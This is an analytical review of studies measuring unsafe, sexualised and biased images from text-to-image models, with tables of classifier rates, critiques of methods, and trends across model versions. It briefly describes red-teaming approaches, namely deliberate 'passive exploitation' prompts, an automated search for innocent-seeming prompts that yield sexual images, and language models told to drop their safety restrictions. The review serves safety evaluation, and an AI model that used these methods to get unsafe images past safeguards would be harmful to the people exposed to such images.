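### Four models and four sets of prompts

Qu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older, related model Latent Diffusion, and two open imitations of OpenAI's models, DALL·E 2-demo and DALL·E mini. Each model generated three images for each of 1,434 prompts, giving 17,208 images to classify.

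Only the Lexica set contains prompts that users wrote to make images. For the 4chan set, the researchers searched 13 million posts by real people for toxic sentences with the grammar of a photo caption, then kept the 500 that Stable Diffusion had illustrated most faithfully. They wrote the third set themselves by putting 30 unsafe phrases into one fixed sentence. The fourth set, a harmless baseline, was 500 captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

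The table gives the percentage of images that their classifier labelled unsafe.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2-demo | DALL·E mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 18.13 | 22.00 | 7.67 | 15.53 | 15.83 |
| Lexica prompts | 39.27 | 24.75 | 13.61 | 33.25 | 27.72 |
| Templates | 68.89 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 76.67 | 50.56 |
| Ordinary captions | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
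| All prompts | 18.92 | 15.53 | 7.16 | 16.64 | 14.56 |

The choice of prompt affected the number of unsafe images far more than the choice of model did, which makes passive exploitation practical. Templates produced about a hundred times as many unsafe images as ordinary captions, while the least safe model overall produced less than three times as many as the safest.

The overall figure of 14.56% depends on the mix of prompts. Ordinary captions account for over a third of the images, and without them the average would be about 22%. The template rates are less precise than the rest, since they come from only 90 images per model.

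The 0.50% for ordinary captions amounts to 30 images out of 6,000. The researchers looked at these images and found that only some were really unsafe. One was a sexually explicit picture that Stable Diffusion made from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman. So these models did produce unsafe images from innocent captions, but rarely.

### Does the training data explain the differences?

Qu and colleagues call unsafe training images the root cause of unsafe output. To check, they ran their classifier on 700,000 random images from each model's training data. It labelled between 3.46% and 5.80% of them unsafe. The last column of the table is their measure of how well each model understood the prompts.

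| Model | Training images labelled unsafe (%) | Training images labelled political (%) | Generated images labelled unsafe (%) | Match between prompt and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.29 | 3.99 | 18.92 | 0.40 |
| Latent Diffusion | 5.80 | 3.65 | 15.53 | 0.40 |
| DALL·E 2-demo | 5.66 | 3.58 | 7.16 | 0.31 |
| DALL·E mini | 3.46 | 2.07 | 16.64 | 0.37 |

Political images make up 60% to 75% of the unsafe images in every dataset. The other four categories together account for at most 1.4% to 2.3% of all images, depending on the dataset. Anyone who reads "5% unsafe" as 5% pornography and gore will therefore overestimate the amount by a factor of at least two.

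The classifier's false alarms could also account for much of these percentages. Its test results imply a false-alarm rate of 4% to 5%, about as large as the estimates. The rate on everyday scenes must be far lower, because the classifier flagged only 0.50% of the pictures made from ordinary captions. The rate for web images is probably somewhere in between, but the study doesn't show where, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier only on generated pictures.

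If unsafe training images drive unsafe output, models with dirtier data should produce more unsafe images. Qu and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time. A pair agrees if the model with the higher contamination rate also has the higher unsafe output rate, and disagrees if it has the lower one:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four models make six pairs. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on four, so tau is (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or −0.33. DALL·E mini has the cleanest data and the second-highest unsafe output rate.

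Four models are too few to show whether the data explanation is right, although the result looks like evidence against it. If the two rankings were unrelated, tau would still be at least this far from zero 75% of the time. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match or perfect reversal would turn up by chance in 2 of 24 cases, or 8.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

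The results for single categories are just as inconclusive. Tau was 0.33 for sexual and political images and between 0 and −1 for the others. The ranking was exactly reversed for hateful images, but the classifier had the fewest examples of those to learn from.

Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't fix the comparison's other weaknesses. Three of the four datasets come from LAION and have nearly the same contamination rate, so small classifier errors could change their order. The models also differ in design, size and text encoder. The figure for Stable Diffusion covers only part of its training. Qu and colleagues sampled a subset of images that a program had scored as attractive, but according to Schramowski and colleagues, the developers first trained the model on all of LAION-2B-en and used subsets like this one for later fine-tuning. DALL·E 2-demo was also trained on part of LAION-2B,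 so the two models drew on the same source, yet Stable Diffusion's unsafe output rate was 2.6 times as high.

"Root cause" could also mean that a model needs some unsafe images in its training data to learn what they look like, but that the exact share matters little beyond that. This test doesn't address that possibility, because all four datasets contained unsafe images and the study has no dataset without them for comparison. Testing either version of the claim requires models that differ only in their training data, which Friedrich and colleagues later trained. I2P helps even less, because Schramowski and colleagues' main test used one model with one training set. They conclude that inappropriate output "transfers" from unfiltered data, which is a reasonable guess, but a high rate of unsafe output alone can't establish it.

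### Prompt comprehension

Qu and colleagues also suggest that the models differ because some are better at depicting what harmful prompts describe. They measured this with BLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. DALL·E 2-demo, which had the lowest unsafe output rate, also had the lowest average score on the three harmful prompt sets, at 0.31. The other models scored between 0.37 and 0.40.

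This explanation fits the results better than the contamination rates do, but it also rests on only four models. The measure favours Stable Diffusion, because the researchers chose the 4chan posts whose Stable Diffusion images got the highest BLIP scores. Comprehension also depends on the training data. A model trained without images of nudity can't draw a good match for a prompt that asks for it, so a low score may result from cleaner training images.

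Leng and colleagues ran a test that avoids most of these problems. They rewrote the 30 template prompts as longer sentences, then translated those into Chinese. OpenAI's Moderation API labelled 28.0% of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from the English prompts unsafe. It labelled none of the model's images from the Chinese prompts unsafe, but those images were garbled or unrelated to the prompt. For Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that reads some Chinese, the share labelled unsafe fell from 61.3% in English to 19.7% in Chinese.

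Each model's weights and training images were the same in both runs, so differences in the data can't explain the drop. Stable Diffusion 3.5 could generate the unsafe images but couldn't interpret the request. A model evidently needs both the visual knowledge and the ability to connect it to the user's words, which is one reason contamination rates alone may predict unsafe output rates poorly. The test doesn't show where the visual knowledge came from.

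### Newer models on the old prompts

Leng and colleagues also reran the original prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion* on newer models with their filters switched off. They used OpenAI's Moderation API for their main results, but repeated the analysis with Qu and colleagues' classifier, which allows a direct comparison with the 2023 study. The table gives the percentage of images that this classifier labelled unsafe. The last five models are multimodal language models.

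| Model | Lexica prompts | 4chan posts | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2023 study) | 39.3 | 18.1 | 68.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 18.7 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| Bagel | 30.2 | 10.6 | 62.0 |
| Janus | 20.0 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
| Janus Pro | 31.4 | 14.1 | 70.0 |
| TokenFlow | 22.0 | 8.0 | 39.7 |
| VILA-U | 34.5 | 38.7 | 60.7 |

Every newer model produced a smaller share of unsafe images than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the Lexica prompts, though those prompts came from Stable Diffusion's own early users. Janus Pro did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the templates. Stable Diffusion 3.5's unsafe rate of 1.2% on 4chan posts mostly reflects a failure to interpret the posts, since most of its pictures from them were garbled. VILA-U, which produced no garbled pictures in the same check, had more than twice the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifier also agreed with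 human labels on only 73.5% of the newer images, down from 90% in its original test.

Leng and colleagues could use OpenAI's real DALL·E 2 only with its filters on, and it scored 4.3% on the templates. They attribute this score to the filters, which reject many requests before the model generates an image.

I2P scores haven't clearly improved since 2022. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, ran the full set of prompts on four open models. Like Schramowski and colleagues, they made ten images per prompt and used Q16 and NudeNet. The classifiers flagged 24.7% of images from FLUX.1 Dev, 41.7% from Qwen-Image, 42.6% from PixArt and 45.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The last three rates are higher than the 39% from 2022.

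Sexual prompts had the lowest rate of any category for all four models, between 16.5% and 29.6%, compared with 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xue and colleagues suspect that developers now suppress sexual content more strongly than other kinds. That is plausible, but the new rates are only roughly comparable with the old ones, because Xue and colleagues used their own NudeNet settings and made some of the images at low resolution. They also call the I2P prompts "jailbreak" prompts, although Schramowski and colleagues collected them as ordinary user prompts.

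Xue and colleagues also count how many prompts gave at least one flagged image in ten tries. These figures are much higher, at 54.0% for FLUX.1 Dev and 77.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Repeated tries are realistic because a determined user will make them, but more tries also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged 9% of safe images at random, a prompt that gave ten safe images would have a 61% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61).

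Even for a single model, I2P scores vary a lot with the setup. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which also used Q16 and NudeNet, reports 49% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an evaluation set from I2P. For sexual prompts it reports 63%, compared with the 35% that Schramowski and colleagues found. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and studies set different thresholds for it. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, used 0.2, while Xue and colleagues used 0.6, so the same picture could count as nude in one study and not in the other.

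Ziv and Sharif used another set for their main tests of nudity because they found I2P's prompts not explicit enough. Results in *InGuard*, a paper by a team at Alibaba, support that choice. The team gave I2P's pornographic prompts to five recent open models, made one image from each prompt, and had another AI model judge the images. The share judged unsafe ranged from 3.2% for FLUX.2-klein to 16.5% for Z-Image-Turbo. When the same models were given the pornographic prompts in RevGen, the team's own test set, the share ranged from 30.5% to 76.9%.

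The team made RevGen by having an AI model describe real images from the internet in detail, so its prompts are far more direct requests for pornography than most Lexica users' prompts. It tests what a model can draw but doesn't measure how often people ask for such images. I2P is closer to real use, but only to use in the autumn of 2022, and a low score on it is weak evidence that a current model can't produce unsafe images.

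## Biased associations that ordinary words bring out

An ordinary word in a prompt, such as a nationality, can lead to an unsafe image if the training captions tie that word to pornography or violence, even when the prompt contains no unsafe word and describes no unsafe scene. I2P probably contains prompts like this, but they average about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is hard to tell which word is responsible. The effect is much easier to see with short prompts that differ by a single word.

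### The country experiment

For each of 50 countries, Schramowski and colleagues tested a two-word phrase that joined the country's adjective to an everyday noun. The phrase contained nothing sexual, and they chose it because it was ambiguous. Based on web searches, they expected pictures of national flags and comparisons of average physiques that included some lightly dressed people.

They first examined the training data. For each country, they counted how many of the 100 LAION-2B-en images that CLIP placed closest to the phrase showed explicit nudity. For Japan, 90% did, compared with an average of 22% across all 50 countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also in the top five.

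They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 100 images for each phrase, using the same settings and seed (the number that fixes the random draws) for every country. NudeNet checked the images for exposed genitals. Japan again had the highest rate, at over 75%, compared with an average of 35%. Phrases for European, Asian and Oceanic countries produced far more nudity than those for African or American ones.

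Measuring both the data and the output gives stronger evidence than measuring either alone. Japan topped both lists, which would happen one time in 50 if the lists were unrelated. The other 49 countries also help rule out simpler explanations, because the rate should have gone up for every country if the noun itself led to nudity or NudeNet flagged too many pictures.

The main weakness is that CLIP both picked the 100 training images and encoded Stable Diffusion's prompts. If CLIP already linked Japan with nudity, the search would favour nude images even if they were a small part of LAION's pictures of Japan, and the encoder would push the generated images towards nudity too. Searching the captions directly, as Birhane and colleagues did, would have avoided any such bias in the search.

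The 100 nearest images are also a tiny part of a dataset of 2.32 billion, and they don't show what share of all images captioned with the word are pornographic. The researchers' copy was missing about 8% of the dataset. The researchers also don't report a correlation between data and output across all 50 countries, so the argument relies mostly on Japan.

Schramowski and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The average rate of nudity fell to 12%. We would expect such a fall if the bias came from the training data, but version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so filtering may not explain the whole drop. Nobody retrained the same model on changed data to isolate the effect.

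The association also partly remained under Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers pictures away from unsafe subjects. It reduced the rate in version 1.4 to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Countries whose prompts had produced more nudity before still tended to produce more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

### A different ranking of countries

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, got a very different ranking with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote 136 prompts asking for a front-facing photo of a person, man, woman or nonbinary person. Most prompts also named one of six continents or 27 countries. They generated 50 images for each prompt.

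The researchers hadn't planned to study sexualisation, but they noticed that the model's built-in filter was blacking out pictures of women from certain countries. They then ran a detector that scores images in several categories, including "sexy", meaning sexual but not pornographic. The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for images of Venezuelan women, 0.73 for Colombian women, 0.39 for Indian women, 0.16 for British women and 0.13 for Japanese women.

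Japan was the most extreme case in one study and near the bottom in the other. Ghosh and Caliskan used a newer model trained on filtered data, asked for photos of faces, and measured suggestiveness instead of exposed genitals. Any of these differences could change the ranking. A country's rank therefore reflects the test as much as the training data, which Ghosh and Caliskan partly blame but didn't examine.

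The scores are also rough. The paper describes them as probabilities for separate categories, but the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for Colombian women add up to 1.24.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't specify

Many learned associations affect who appears in a picture, whether or not it is sexual. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four neutral prompts, including "a person" and "someone", to Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and made 400 images with each prompt and model, 3,200 in all. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, classed 96.4% of the people as white. That label is crude, since separate skin-colour measurements showed a fair number of medium tones in Google's pictures.

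The two models leaned opposite ways on gender: Google's drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's drew men 70.6%. A small change of wording could reverse the result. OpenAI's model drew men in 99.2% of the "human being" images but women in 72.5% of the "someone" images. If both models only copied the same skew from the web, they should lean the same way. Different training data or different tuning after training could explain why they don't, but outsiders can't check because the data is secret.

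Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used five gender-neutral prompts for each of 20 jobs to make 8,000 images with four generations of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace classed 76.4% of the people as men. The share was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so newer models weren't steadily fairer. Even for the ten jobs that women have historically dominated, 57.6% of the images showed men.

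These percentages depend on DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown set to return a label even when it couldn't find a face. One of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the program on 48. The sample is small, but errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a majority this large.

According to US labour statistics, women make up about 50% of the workforce on average across the 20 jobs, and 48% of scientists. The models drew women in only 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. Gupta and Brown call such shortfalls "amplification", but they compare the models with the workforce, not with the training data. If most of the scientists in the training images are men, a model could match the share of women in its data exactly and still fall far short of the workforce figure.

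### The bias amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its actual training data. For each occupation, they calculated:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive result means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. In one of the paper's examples, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% in the generated ones. These figures are 25 and 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

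Researchers tested 62 occupations. For each one, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 images from each of four prompts, and they sampled 500 LAION images whose captions mentioned the job. They used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets, keeping only images with a single face and a confident prediction. On average, the model amplified the gender skew in the LAION images by 12.57 points.

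This is the paradox. Training pushes a model to match its data, so why would it exaggerate?

This is in large part because people write captions differently from test prompts. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did. Captions are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

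In an invented example, the training data contains images of 20 female and 80 male mechanics. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the female share drops from 20% to about 10%. A model that draws women 10% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention gender therefore matches the remaining images, even though it seems to have halved the female share in the full data.

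Captions can also use the same word for different kinds of people. The people called "president" in LAION's captions include heads of companies and clubs, whereas Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. They removed captions that mentioned gender, picked the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, or did both. They measured closeness with a separate language model, which kept the biases of Stable Diffusion's text encoder out of the selection. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

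| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The final test used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but the test is too easy for some captions, because the model nearly always draws a woman when the caption contains "female". For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

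### Do models make their data worse?

These results undercut many claims that a model amplifies the bias in its training data. About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared once the captions resembled the prompts. The rest may be real. For prompts that asked for a "portrait photo", amplification was still 8.72 points after both adjustments. Guidance could explain some of the remaining amplification, since it makes pictures less varied.

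The averages also exclude every occupation where the training data leaned towards one gender and the generated images towards the other. Gupta and Brown's results suggest that such reversals could be common if the training data resembles the workforce, so the averages may omit some of the worst distortions.

Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't separate the biases of the image model from those of its text encoder. Girrbach and colleagues help with this problem because they also tested versions of CLIP trained entirely on LAION-400M. For one of these, the gender imbalance in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender associations, depending on the test photographs. Because no hidden dataset could have contributed to this result, it is better evidence that models learn associations from captions, though it is still only indirect evidence for image generators.

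A strong correlation between the imbalances in a model's training data and those in its output also doesn't rule out amplification. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the data would still predict its output perfectly.

The same caution applies to the country experiment. Average nudity rose from 22% in the data to 35% in the output, while Japan's figure fell from 90% to about 75%. These changes are weak evidence about whether the model amplifies nudity, because the 100 nearest images aren't a matched sample of captions. Many pornographic images probably have sexual words in their captions, and the test phrase had none. A fairer comparison would use captions that name the country but contain no sexual terms.

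If nine in ten pictures generated for "engineer" show men, the output is equally unfair whether the model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data or reproduced the imbalance among plainly captioned images. But the cause matters to a developer choosing a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. This would help with a mismatch in wording but wouldn't remove an imbalance in the pictures.

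### Deliberate use and accidental exposure

A person who knows that naming a certain nationality in a prompt brings up nudity can do so on purpose, which is passive exploitation. Another person could type the same phrase for a health leaflet and be shocked by the result. The model responds the same way to both, so tests of its output can't show whether the user intended it. In 2023, Schramowski and colleagues were already concerned about accidental exposure, because public websites offered Stable Diffusion to people who didn't know about the problem.

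*ART* (2024) describes an automated search for harmless prompts that accidentally produce unsafe images. One language model writes the prompts, and another guides it towards ones that produce such images. The search found harmless prompts that led to sexual images even from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data had been filtered. This proves that such accidents are possible, but the results don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one, because the search was designed to find failures.

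Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used prompts closer to ordinary use in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. Their prompts described men, women and nonbinary people in everyday terms, such as grey hair or a wide nose, and asked for full-length realistic photos. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers say they trained only on "safe for work" images. Sixty women in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures on a six-point scale from safe to unsafe for work, with three women rating each picture.

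About 22% of the ratings fell in the unsafe half of the scale. Dinkar and colleagues call this "explicit content", but their question covered sexualised pictures as well as nudity, so the share with nudity was probably lower. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the two models, so F-Lite's supposedly safe training data gave it no clear advantage. Unflattering descriptions of women led to more sexualised pictures than neutral ones did.

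The researchers also stress, correctly, that they didn't try to get around the image models' safeguards. But half of the pictures came from longer descriptions by language models, which the researchers had told to avoid their usual safety restrictions. Pictures made without this step got similar ratings, so it probably didn't cause the result.

The 22% is far above the 0.50% that Qu and colleagues found for captions of everyday scenes. Full-length pictures of people give a model many more chances to sexualise someone, and Dinkar and colleagues also counted milder images. How often ordinary users see unsafe pictures depends on what they ask for, so neither figure estimates that rate.

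Biased associations also affect unsafe images that people request deliberately. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models with 40 prompts for nudity, sex or violence, none of which mentioned race. The DeepFace classifier labelled about 12% of the people in all the images as Black, but about 25% of those in scenes of gang violence. In nude and sexual images, it labelled 8% as Black and 41% as white. A user who wants a violent picture may therefore also get and spread a racist stereotype.

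Schneider and Hagendorff say this bias very likely comes from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues found that Black people appear unusually often in images with crime-related captions, which fits that explanation. But Schneider and Hagendorff didn't examine the data, and they used only two prompts about collective violence. Stable Diffusion 3 didn't show the pattern at all.

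## Comparisons of released models

Researchers can look for the effect of cleaner training data by giving the same prompts to successive versions of a model. But as with the four models that Qu and colleagues compared, the data is rarely the only difference. A new version usually draws sharper pictures and follows prompts better, and its developer may have suppressed some subjects and allowed others. Any of these changes can affect how often the model produces unsafe images.

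Generation settings also affect how much unsafe output a model produces. Ziv and Sharif ran the same models with the same random seeds but cut the number of denoising steps to 16. Almost every measure of unsafe output rose, and NudeNet's rate went up by about 10% on average. The training data was identical in both runs, so it can't explain the increase.

A faster version of a model can produce fewer unsafe images than the original. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo is a version of 3.5 Large adapted to generate images in as few as four steps. When Leng and colleagues gave both models their longer template prompts, 20.0% of Turbo's images were unsafe, compared with 28.0% for the original.

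### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their 1,334 prompts were the 4chan, Lexica and template prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*, plus 200 each from I2P and DiffusionDB, a large collection of users' prompts and images. Each version made ten images per prompt, and Stable Diffusion's own image filter labelled them.

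| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | October 2022 | December 2022 | July 2023 |
| Training images | English part of LAION-5B, unfiltered | LAION-5B, filtered for sexual images | Undisclosed |
| Size of denoising network (parameters) | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Average share of images flagged | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |

The rate of unsafe images fell by nearly a third between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, when filtering of the training data began, and again with XL. Stable Cascade, a related model from February 2024, had a rate of 11.7%, about the same as XL.

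The percentages are unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the images by hand, and the filter was right on 80% of the 1,992 images they agreed about. Labelling every image safe would have been more accurate, because 85% of them were safe. The downward trend is more believable, because Qu and colleagues' classifier also showed it in the sample, with rates of 16.3%, 12.4% and 10.1%.

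The choice of prompts also favours the newer versions. The researchers took prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB only if the accompanying image had already been flagged as unsafe, and they chose the 4chan posts that an early version of Stable Diffusion had illustrated most faithfully. Together, these prompts make up 900 of the 1,334. A newer model that was no safer overall, but failed on different prompts, would have scored better on this test.

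Gender bias got worse over the same period. Wu and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of ten occupations. On average, the more common gender made up 92% of the people in version 1.5's pictures, 96% in version 2.1's and 99% in XL's. Gupta and Brown later tested four versions and found no such steady trend. Wu (2025) includes the earlier comparison in a doctoral thesis, *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle*, and concludes that both safety and bias remain "under-addressed".

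### What the filter removed

Results by category give a better idea of what filtering did. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), a paper that proposes an add-on safety system, compares version 1.4, trained on unfiltered data, with version 2.1. It uses the same seven categories as I2P. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images the paper reports.

| Category | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 with its image filter on | Version 2.1 |
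|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Violence | 32 | 28 | 27 |
| Shocking | 37 | 31 | 35 |
| Self-harm | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| Hate | 23 | 18 | 25 |
| Harassment | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| Illegal activity | 23 | 22 | 20 |

The rate of sexual images fell by 8 percentage points between the two versions, while the average rate for the other six categories fell by only 1 point, from 27% to 26%. Version 2.1 also has a larger text encoder, but a general change in how well the model processes prompts should affect every category. If the encoder and other changes affected sexual images as much as the rest, the filter accounts for about 7 of the 8 points, though that assumption may not hold exactly. The drop is still concentrated in the category the developers filtered, which is stronger evidence of the filter's effect than a lower overall rate would be.

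The middle column also helps interpret the study by Wu and colleagues. Stable Diffusion's image filter removed about two thirds of the sexual images but far fewer of the others, so the falling rates in the study mostly describe sexual content. When two of the researchers checked the images from the template prompts by eye, they found that violent, disturbing, hateful and political images were about as unsafe in all three versions.

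The likely reason is that LAION's tags for unsafe images mainly identified pornographic and sexualised pictures, so a developer who relied on them would have left most of the gore and hate propaganda in the training data.

Filtering didn't eliminate nudity either. Version 2.1 still drew nude women in response to some prompts that named artists known for nudes. In one case the user asked for clothes, but the model drew ones that left the figure exposed. Wu and colleagues think the model had linked certain artistic terms with nudity and couldn't separate them.

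Several gaps in the filtering could have preserved that link. In the UnsafeBench tests, LAION's detector tended to miss nudity in the style of a painting. Version 2.1 was trained further with a less restrictive filter, which would have let back in some images that the first filter excluded. The text encoder in the 2.0 release was trained on data that had not been filtered for sexual material.

XL handled the artists' names much better. The researchers examined its pictures for 29 prompts with indirect sexual cues, mostly artists' names or other artistic terms. All the pictures were safe and plausibly matched the prompts. For 19 of 21 prompts with explicit sexual words, the pictures were safe but only partly matched the request. XL may have learned little about these subjects, or its developers may have suppressed them in some other way. Wu and colleagues suspect that the developers filtered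 out explicit images and added more art, but nobody outside the company can check. XL's denoising network is also three times as large, so its lower score is weak evidence about the effect of training data.

### The 17-model trend

Friedrich and colleagues studied a longer period and found the opposite trend. They tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) released between October 2022 and early 2026. Their test set contains 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to produce unsafe images, split equally among nine categories. They used LlavaGuard to evaluate the images.

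The rate of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the whole period. The rates for hate and self-harm rose fastest, while the rate for nudity stayed flat.

The strength of the trend is measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank by release date and its rank by unsafe output rate. A value of 1 means every new model was less safe than the one before, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.58. If release date and safety were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015).

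The trend is probably not due to chance, but release order accounts for only about a third of the variation in the safety ranking (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The p-value is also calculated as if the models were independent, although successive models from one developer often share data and methods. Friedrich, who took part in the comparison, works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models.

This trend doesn't necessarily contradict the fall from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL. Wu and colleagues used mainly sexual prompts and a filter that mainly detects sexual images, and the three versions they tested span only nine months. Sexual content and nudity are two of the nine categories in the newer test, so improvements in those categories have less effect on the total.

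### How the choice of prompts can reverse the result

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also concludes that more capable models are riskier. It tested eight open models on its own set of 6,432 prompts, covering 14 categories, with two images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one risky image for 79.0% of the prompts, compared with 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 90.3% for HiDream, the most capable of the eight.

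But they had kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which tends to raise the scores of both. A supplementary test shows how much the scores depend on the prompts. It covers only sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, and uses the same two detectors for every prompt set. The table gives the percentage of images the detectors flagged for each model, from least to most capable.

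| Model | *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts | I2P prompts | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44.7 | 33.6 | 69.0 |
| PixArt | 53.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| SDXL | 41.2 | 28.6 | 60.8 |
| FLUX | 34.6 | 23.1 | 75.8 |
| CogView4 | 37.3 | 25.7 | 76.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 42.2 | 32.1 | 78.5 |
| Janus Pro | 78.2 | 57.4 | 85.3 |
| HiDream | 32.7 | 22.4 | 76.5 |

FLUX and HiDream look safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the older prompts and less safe on the new ones. The rank correlation between capability and unsafe output is 0.79 on the new prompts and −0.33 on I2P. Eight models are too few to show that more capable models are safer on I2P, but the results show that whether newer models are less safe depends on the prompts.

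The selection of the new prompts explains part of the reversal, but probably not all of it, because CogView4 and HiDream were not used to choose those prompts and also scored higher than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on them.

### Competing explanations for the rise

A general weakening of safeguards doesn't easily explain the 17-model trend, because it should have increased nudity too. Some developers clearly still suppress nudity. In the main *T2I-RiskyPrompt* test, PixArt produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts, often drawing something that didn't match the request, but it produced risky images for 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflict. Other developers seem to do less, since FLUX produced explicit pornography for 95.5% of the relevant prompts and Janus Pro for 97.4%. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a developer may target only illegal material, such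 as child abuse images, and so meet its own policy while doing badly on a broader test.

Selective filtering could explain why nudity did not rise along with hate and self-harm, if developers kept removing sexual images from the training data and left the rest. It does not explain why the other categories rose, because leaving hateful images in the data would not by itself make newer models produce more of them.

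A rise in hate and self-harm images could come from training data that contains more unsafe images, and this is hard to rule out when developers keep their data secret. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because hate and self-harm were among the categories that changed least when Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe images in their own training experiment.

They suggest that greater realism and capability could raise the measured rates even if safeguards stayed the same. As support, they report that further training on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures raised the unsafe output rate of every model they had trained. This shows that a model can become less safe without being trained on new unsafe images, but it doesn't show that realism is the reason. Pictures can also count as unsafe without looking real. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026),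 people rated 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe images as clearly realistic, but only 30.9% of its harmful ones.

More direct evidence points to better understanding of prompts. A hateful or self-harm scene often depends on how people and objects relate, so a model that interprets the prompt poorly will tend to leave out the harmful meaning. The same is true of theft, where the share of risky images in the main *T2I-RiskyPrompt* test rose from 72.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 90.9% for Stable Diffusion 3. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev depicted the requested harmful subject for 90.8% of 500 unsafe prompts, well above the other models it compared, and attributes this to the model's ability to follow instructions.

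Leng and colleagues found that both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 garbled most of their images from the convoluted 4chan prompts, while none of the five multimodal language models garbled more than 4.5%. A model that stops garbling images will produce more unsafe ones from such prompts, even if its training data contains no more unsafe material.

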